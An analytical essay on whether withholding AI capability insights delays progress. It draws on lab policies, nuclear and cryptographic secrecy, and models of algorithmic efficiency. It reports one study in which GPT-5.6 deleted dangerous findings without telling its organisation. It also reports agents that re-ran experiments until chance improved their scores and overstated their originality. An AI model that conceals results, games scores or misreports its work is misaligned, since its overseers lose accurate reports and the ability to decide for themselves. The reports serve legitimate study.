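Amodei himself defends the strategy differently, calling it a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible, and pressure from recruits, customers and the media would lead competitors to copy them. Anthropic would also publish safety techniques for other companies to adopt. He distinguishes this strategy from building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits to many mistakes but thinks the company's record supports the strategy as a whole.

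Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards both better practices and superintelligence. He believes that even the best company's practices are inadequate, in which case this example would do more harm than good. He also points out that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for using every capability insight in-house, because Anthropic could leave some of them unused, fall slightly behind and keep much of its influence.

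### Fourteen days without the new model

Amodei's essay of November 2026 also announced limits on Anthropic itself. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called the wait an experiment and hopes it is a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

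The wait is closer to not pursuing insights than to hiding them. A hidden insight can leak, and the company can still train models with it. During the two-week wait, Anthropic does not use its most capable model to look for capability insights, so nobody can leak or build on what the model would have found. The wait can therefore push back the leader's own date, which secrecy could not do in the example.

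The restriction is mild, since human researchers and older models can carry on with capability research. But it also favours safety work. Because it covers only capability research, Anthropic's safety researchers can use the new model two weeks before their capability colleagues do. Such a wait is one of the few ways a company can apply differential progress to its own staff.

Amodei recommends a much longer period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, as a legal requirement for frontier companies. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, though Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate what each version would achieve:

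| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates and are very uncertain. They also assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but a voluntary experiment by one company may not last that long. The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because each generation of models helps to build the next, so the waits accumulate.

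Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Research on new methods continues in the meantime, and in Lifland's model the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

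Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by postponing. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be an egregious deception and that somebody would expose it. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could check whether anyone uses a new model for capability research in its first 14 days, which is much easier than checking whether safety is a company's reason for keeping a training method secret.

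### Models that staff do not want released

Some employees would go further and keep the strongest models inside the companies for good. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts given to the news site Axios by more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some people at the companies and in the wider research community were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others were discussing whether to train new ones at all.

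Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the company may still be unable to control it and can use it to build a more powerful successor. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

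Internal use would also leave governments and outside researchers knowing less about what the best models can do, which Christiano considered a major danger. One compromise is to offer customers specialised products, for example in science and mathematics, without giving them general access to the model. That would preserve some of the income and some of the public evidence of what the model can do, but it would not reduce the danger from the company's own use.

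### When a model hides the result

People can decide whether to withhold a discovery only if they know about it. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what AI models do with their own dangerous discoveries. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had verified a result that no human could find in a lifetime. It could send its organisation only a progress report, and such reports often leaked to the military. There were eight main findings each in mathematics, biology and physics, and five in each field were dual-use (open to both beneficial use and misuse). Each prompt combined one main finding with two or three additional ones, and never described any of them as dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of episodes it deleted the finding without reporting it. In one episode it deleted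 the only copy of a proof about factoring large numbers quickly, which would break much of today's encryption, and reported only the ordinary results. Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted a finding, and always reported it when they did. The warning about the military gave the models a strong reason for concealment, so GPT-5.6 may conceal findings far less often in ordinary research. But when a model deletes a result without reporting it, people cannot choose to share it with trusted colleagues, use it for safety work or publish it later.

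## How long withheld discoveries stayed unknown in other sciences

AI companies rarely reveal what they are keeping private, so outsiders can't measure how long it takes others to make the same discoveries. Nuclear physics and cryptography have better records. Archives and declassified papers sometimes show when a discovery was made in secret and when someone else made it independently. The gaps between the two range from a few days to about 16 years.

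### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could trigger a reaction that released two more neutrons, each of those could trigger the same reaction, and the repeated doubling would release an enormous amount of energy. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and arranged for the British government to keep the patent secret. He didn't know which element would work or how, and British physicists mostly ignored him.

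*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names only one other person who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the next few years, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Then in December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. When the news spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week, though almost nobody had in the previous five years.

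Physicists now needed to know whether fission released neutrons, and how many. Szilard, who had moved to New York, feared a German bomb and asked Fermi, at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard also wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed with no cable, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently that month.

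Szilard persuaded his colleagues to ask their journal to delay printing, and his friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to establish who was first, but journals would hold them back while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised support.

Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, but he also expected someone else to break the pact, in which case his team would lose the credit and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the margins of the Columbia group were promoting the pact. A news service had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced his team's result. On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain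 and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

Weart thinks the campaign, which a single refusal defeated, came very close to succeeding. It might have gained some months, because few laboratories could do the experiment and only Paris and Columbia were attempting it.

A similar scheme worked a year later. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists decided which to hold back, and Breit told authors he expected to publish their work eventually with its original date. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American fission researchers published. It had no legal power, but nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office, and physicists had begun to feel practically at war.

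### The graphite measurement

The secret that people most often credit with hindering Germany concerned graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons or the chain reaction will die out. Graphite is a form of carbon, which absorbs few neutrons, but a boron atom absorbs roughly 200,000 times as many as a carbon atom, so four or five boron atoms per million are enough to double the graphite's absorption.

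In spring 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured how readily a carbon nucleus captures a neutron, and got a figure of 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the figure secret.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg, using graphite from Siemens, the purest that Germany produced in quantity. They got 9.2 millibarns. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned some graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. That left 7.5 for carbon itself, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

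*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) explains that much of the boron escaped during burning, so too little remained in the ash. Fermi had encountered the same puzzle two weeks earlier, and Szilard guessed the reason.

Germany settled on heavy water as its moderator and depended on a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord thinks that withholding it probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water. But he notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

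Park and colleagues reject the story that a mistaken measurement cost Germany its reactor. By April 1941, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had found boron in the Siemens graphite, at about seven atoms per million. A German army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans also had serious doubts about graphite. They succeeded after finding unusually pure petroleum coke (a solid left over from oil refining) in Pennsylvania and heating the graphite to higher temperatures. With modern corrections, the Siemens graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites. Siemens had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940, and German steelmakers badly needed the coke that was available.

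This considerably weakens the case that secrecy mattered. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon was suitable, which Werner Heisenberg had already predicted in 1939 with the same value of 3 millibarns. They might have suspected impurities sooner, but they would still have lacked the coke. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans ordered 250 tons for their first working reactor.

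Katja Grace reached a similarly modest verdict when she studied Szilard for MIRI to learn whether his example held lessons for AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of her study, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace he thought Szilard's most important contribution was getting physicists to review each other's papers for security, a system that gradually turned into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The people who set it up had expected it to be temporary.

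### Plutonium and the reactor lattice

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that might release explosive energy. He held back his paper at Szilard's request. According to Ord, German physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by that July, and British physicists had it by early 1941. Soviet physicists learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Soviet physicists could have found an important clue in June 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published the creation of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, but they noticed that paper only after the spies' reports.

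The other secret was how to arrange uranium in a reactor. In July 1939 Szilard realised that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice inside the moderator would work much better than an even mixture. He withheld his detailed paper on reactors in February 1940. German physicists mostly used alternating layers, and they first tried a lattice in February 1945, more than five years after Szilard thought of it. The lattice brought them close to a working reactor a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Secrecy may have mattered more here than for graphite, since the Germans could have built a lattice without any new material.

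Secrecy also gave information away. Soviet scientists inferred that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government released a report on the project, then deleted a sentence about a problem that can stall a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two versions and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

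### Two secrets in cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them, so strangers can write to her securely. This requires a trapdoor function, a calculation that anyone can do but only someone with a special piece of information can easily reverse.

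James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea of public-key encryption in 1969. According to *Non-secret encryption*, he could not find a suitable function for it. Clifford Cocks, a young recruit, found essentially the system now called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, another internal GCHQ paper, dates Ellis's report to January 1970 and Cocks's to November 1973. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* on Schneier on Security, their colleague Malcolm Williamson invented a method in 1974 that was very similar to one now named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman.

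Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of this work when they published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Three researchers at MIT found RSA the next year. Academics reached Ellis's idea nearly seven years after he did, Cocks's after three or four years, and Williamson's after about two. GCHQ took almost four years to get from the general idea to RSA, while academics took about one year once the idea was public.

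GCHQ invented public-key cryptography first but did not reveal this until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. The inventors therefore waited over 20 years for public credit. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ kept its work secret for 27 years, but the idea became public in less than seven because researchers outside GCHQ invented it independently.

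IBM and the American government kept another cryptographic discovery from the public for much longer. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became an American national standard in 1977. Coppersmith, a member of the team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had already known a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

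The attacker arranges for the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes its secret key into a message with an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of binary digits and gives 1 wherever they differ. For two messages *a* and *b* and a key *k*,

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out of the difference between the messages, so the attacker still knows that difference after the cipher has mixed in the key. The cipher then looks up new values in fixed tables, and some differences come out more often than others. The attacker can eventually work out the key by following the most likely differences through all 16 rounds of DES.

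The IBM team chose the tables in DES to make this attack very hard. Attacking full DES takes about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. The team published the cipher but not its reasons for the design, because it concluded after discussions with the National Security Agency that the reasons would reveal the attack and weaken America's advantage over other countries.

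Part of the method became public in 1988, when Bert den Boer used it against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed that it could break a version of DES shortened to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The gap between discovery and publication was therefore 14 to 16 years.

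IBM had used the insight to protect its own cipher, DES, but NTT designed FEAL without knowing about it. Many people also suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES, when it was actually keeping secret how it had made the cipher stronger.

### Why the gaps differ

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | New York, March 1939 | Paris, March 1939 | days or weeks |
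| Plutonium could fuel a bomb | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940 | 2 months |
| Lattice reactor | United States, July 1939 | Germany, February 1945 | 5½ years |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | United States, 1976 | nearly 7 years |
| RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | United States, 1977 | 3 to 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | several countries, 1988–1990 | 14 to 16 years |

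The number of people looking explains part of the variation. If each capable researcher has a 1% chance per year of finding an idea, ten researchers will take about ten years on average and a hundred will take about one. Few academics studied ciphers in the 1970s. Those who did had a practical reason to think about public keys, because computer networks were beginning to connect people who had never met. They probably had less reason to look for new attacks on a cipher that seemed secure.

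The chance of finding an idea also depends on what people already know. Plutonium was a short step from published physics, so several countries soon thought of using it. No recent discovery or sudden event made differential cryptanalysis obvious. A group may also stop looking because it thinks it already has an answer, as the German physicists did with their layered reactors.

### How often people make the same discovery

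In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. He argued that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because publication stopped other people who were working toward the same result. The discoveries fell within a single year in about a fifth of his cases and were spread over a decade or more in about a third.

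Such lists cannot directly show how likely rediscovery is, because they leave out ideas that only one person had. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model in which scientists find ideas at random, like blindfolded people picking apples. The number of people who find each idea then follows a Poisson distribution with average *m*, and the ratio of ideas with three finders to ideas with two is *m*/3. In Merton's figures, this ratio is 51/179 = 0.28, so *m* is about 0.85. The chance that nobody else finds a particular person's idea is then e^(−0.85), or about 43%.

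This is only a rough guide, because the model treats all ideas as equally easy to find and Merton's cases come from a world in which most scientists published. Many people can also search for a useful idea without finding it. Ord reports that American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium during the war. Small groups later made them work with relatively minor changes based on existing engineering, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

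### American patents in the Second World War

Gross (2022) studied secrecy on a much larger scale in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm national defence. Officials issued more than 11,000 orders, covering subjects from radar to synthetic materials. From 1941 an inventor who disobeyed could go to prison for two years. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on 30 November 1945.

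Gross identified 8,475 secret applications in archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the government kept secret for longer. Officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would have been misleading. Gross instead used the fact that secrecy ended at the same time for the applications he studied. One filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one filed in summer 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical class, and checked how the difference changed as the secrecy period shortened. He also tracked 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

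He measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the earlier one. In the whole sample, longer secrecy had no detectable effect. But among inventors who were not contractors of the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to comparable patents. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. Contractors' patents showed no effect of secrecy either, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

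The lost citations came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, a gap Gross calls a "lost generation". The difference faded in later years, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work without permanently suppressing the inventions.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. Technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945. Almost none of the chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents were in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues. The orders also discouraged inventors. Firms that received many of them moved their patenting away from the affected technologies until at least 1960, and small firms without government research contracts shifted the most.

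This is the best evidence that withholding can delay what other people build, but it does not show how long others would take to find the same invention. An American who independently reinvented a secret device and applied for a patent would probably have received a secrecy order too, so the second discovery would also have stayed secret.

### What carries over to AI

An AI researcher who keeps an idea to herself has no control over people who find it later. The wartime orders bound every American applicant, and GCHQ's staff worked under state secrecy. Szilard's voluntary plan of 1939 is a closer parallel, and it failed because one laboratory refused to take part. Breit's voluntary scheme succeeded with the help of a few journal editors, but AI researchers can post papers online without asking anyone. They also disagree about the danger far more than American physicists did in June 1940.

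The fields in these historical cases were small. Two teams were measuring fission neutrons in early 1939, and three people at GCHQ did most of the work on public keys. AI has many thousands of researchers, and AI agents can now run experiments too, so an ordinary improvement that someone withholds is likely to be rediscovered much sooner than differential cryptanalysis was.

The comparison with AI holds better for materials. Germany could have learned Fermi's figure and still lacked pure graphite, just as an AI company can learn a training method and still lack the chips to use it. Withholding an idea therefore delays a rival most when the rival already has everything else it needs.

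Known cases are also a biased sample. Historians can date a gap only if the secret comes out and somebody else has made the same discovery. An idea that its finder never revealed and nobody has found since leaves no record, which makes secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. But very short gaps go unrecorded too, because a researcher who withholds an idea for a month and then sees it in someone else's paper has little reason to tell anyone.

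## Whether withholding an idea slows AI progress

In nuclear physics and cryptography, the gap between a secret discovery and its rediscovery ranged from days to about 16 years. The delay to progress depends on the length of this gap, how much the idea would have helped, and what others discovered in the meantime. A field can go years without a minor idea and still progress almost as fast.

### How many months an idea is worth

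Algorithmic progress is improvement in what AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Suppose that efficiency across the field doubles every *D* months and that one idea multiplies it by *g*. The idea is then worth

*s* = *D* × log₂(*g*)

months of ordinary progress. The logarithm counts how many doublings the idea supplies. If *D* is 8 and *g* is 1.5, the idea supplies 0.585 of a doubling, which normally takes the field 4.7 months. Developers who lack the idea are therefore 4.7 months behind where they would otherwise be.

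Withholding an idea sets AI developers back only until someone else rediscovers it. Other people keep finding other improvements at the usual pace in the meantime, so when developers combine the rediscovered idea with those improvements, they reach the efficiency they would have had if the finder had published immediately.

Withholding therefore delays a dangerous milestone only if the milestone would have arrived before the rediscovery. Suppose that with publication it would arrive after *T* months, and that without publication others find the idea after *r* months. If *r* is less than *T*, there is no delay. Otherwise the delay is *s* or *r* − *T*, whichever is smaller. For an idea worth 4.7 months that others find after a year:

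| Milestone arrives if the finder publishes | Delay from withholding |
|---|---|
| after 24 months | none |
| after 10 months | 2 months |
| after 3 months | 4.7 months |

On this model, secrecy about efficiency achieves most when powerful AI is near. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development. That is about 14 months away, so withholding an idea would cause no delay if others will find it in six months, but would cause a delay equal to all the time the idea could save if it stays secret for two years. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 should assume that others will have found nearly all of today's secrets by then. In 2018, Soares came to a different conclusion about MIRI's work because he was thinking of abstract concepts that might take decades to become useful.

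The field does not fully catch up after rediscovering an idea if people would have used it to find other ideas in the meantime. H3 led to Mamba within a year, for example, and any method that saves computing power lets researchers run more experiments. If the lack of an idea makes the whole field a fraction *f* slower for *r* months, the lasting loss is *f* × *r* months of progress. A field that is 2% slower for a year loses about a week. The loss can also last if nobody ever finds the idea, or if developers commit to an incompatible design before somebody finds it.

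### How fast algorithms improve

The eight-month figure for *D* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper by the research group Epoch AI. It analysed more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over that range, an idea that makes training 1.5 times as efficient equals between 2.9 and 8.2 months of algorithmic progress.

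This estimate assumes that a better algorithm saves everyone the same fraction of their computing power. Epoch's team also tried a version in which new algorithms changed how quickly models improve with size, but this effect appeared very small in the data.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion through experiments. Epoch's estimate implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so the small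 experiments had hardly shown it. With this included, the researchers could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times.

The experiments are better evidence on this point than Epoch's statistics, because published models usually differ in design, data and size at once. They suggest that a few large ideas matter far more than a typical improvement, and that *g* depends on who is using the idea. Developers at the frontier gained tens of thousands of times in efficiency, while small developers gained at most a hundredfold over eleven years, or one doubling every 20 months.

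An idea whose advantage grows with scale is hard to recognise, since it may look unimpressive until somebody spends a lot of money testing it. A safety researcher with a few chips could publish such an idea without suspecting it was dangerous. But a rival with equally few chips could also find it and dismiss it, so the idea might stay unknown for longer than its simplicity would suggest.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence on scale with the formula

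*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is a model's capability, *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T*, in this formula, is the computing power used to train it. With *A* at 50 and *T* at 100, capability is 5,000. Raising *A* to 100 doubles it to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 200 achieves nothing until the company has more computing power. Withholding an insight at that point would delay nothing yet, and others would have until the next big purchase of chips to find it. The same paper mentions another possible explanation for the experimental results, which is that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a shortage of chips might lead them to look for a different kind of improvement.

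A current value for *D* is harder to find. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the same speedup applies to algorithms alone, *D* could be as low as three months at a leading company. Four months is a reasonable but very uncertain working figure.

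| Gain in efficiency from the idea | Worth if *D* is 8 months | Worth if *D* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 17 days | 9 days |
| 1.26 times | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 13 months |

The faster the field moves, the less time withholding an idea delays it. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats the contest as a record of many people's work on one problem. In October 2024, Muon, a new method of adjusting a network's weights during training, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. This 1.26-fold speedup saved far more time than most entries do.

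Even a published idea takes time to reach the largest models. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. If the inventor had kept Muon secret and Moonshot had found it independently in time to train Kimi K2, the secrecy would not have delayed the model.

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a model as large as the full one and said in early June that he would release it on 1 July.

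Later that month Leahy changed his mind, after talking to people at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI. They persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 itself. Someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then AI researchers would need to be in the habit of holding back. That habit would be harder to form if one student could override the first serious attempt at restraint. Leahy had also discovered that his copy performed worse than the original.

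On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Leahy's decision therefore kept a model of this size from the public for seven weeks at most. OpenAI waited nearly nine months, but its caution made a difference for only a little over six. Both withheld a trained model, not an idea, since OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper. The case shows how long others took to raise the money and do the engineering when they already knew roughly what to build.

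Leahy was trying to support a norm, which can be worthwhile even when a particular act of restraint achieves nothing, so the argument that persuaded him did not depend on the length of the delay. But the norm was weak, and in 2020 Leahy himself co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built large language models and released them to the public.

### The method behind o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that earn a reward. It also said o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to think. But it kept the details of the method private and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to preserve its competitive advantage.

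Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's preview on hard mathematics tests. Alibaba followed within about a week and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its finished model, R1, and a paper explaining how the company had trained it. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. On the same day, Moonshot AI described its method for training a similar model.

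Rivals took between ten weeks and a little over four months to match o1. DeepSeek's method was simpler than many outsiders had guessed. It mainly rewarded the model for correct final answers to problems that a computer could check, and DeepSeek reported that two more elaborate approaches had failed. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a very small model for about $30. Their speed suggests that publishing a method can help people with little money a great deal, even when the richest companies already have it.

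OpenAI had probably kept the idea secret for much longer than four months. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had a promising project called Q*, which seems to have been an early version of the work behind o1. If so, OpenAI had at least part of the idea ten months before it released the preview, and no rival released a comparable model during that time. Rivals moved quickly once o1 showed that the approach worked, as Bostrom's account of idea hazards would predict. A safety researcher who withholds an idea would not launch a product based on it, so her secret could last longer than OpenAI's did after September 2024.

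But DeepSeek had already done some of the work behind R1 before it saw o1. In February 2024, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which may have saved DeepSeek some work.

The gap between companies gives a broader check on how much withholding an idea slows progress. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The leader keeps many methods private, and all of them together, along with its other advantages, give it only that much of a lead. Some of its secrets could each be worth a lead longer than that, because rivals' own secrets partly offset them. Even so, few single ideas can be holding a rival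 back by as much as a year.

### Whether AI researchers shorten the gap

Until recently, a withheld idea stayed secret until another person thought of it, but AI agents can now propose ideas and run experiments too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that comes close to measuring rediscovery directly. The test was based on a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method by as much as the human-invented one did. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

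Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated how original the results were.

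Withholding the human technique would probably have kept it from these two agents, but two attempts are very few. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding the idea, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and a large company could afford that many at thousands of dollars each. Someone would then have to pick out the one real discovery from 300 reports, all written up as successes.

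Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several failed experiments. Even these models did not match the original result, so part of the difficulty was making the idea work, not just thinking of it. An AI agent could therefore think of a withheld idea, fail to implement it properly and reject it as worthless.

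Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found much stronger performance on a narrower skill. They gave models and human experts eight AI research problems, each with a clear numerical score. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

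The two results are compatible because Jaffe and Sherburn's problems did not require a new idea. The researchers used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. The submissions followed known recipes, combined published components or modified one, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did not invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. Forty hours of computing time may be too little for invention, so the result is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it first seems.

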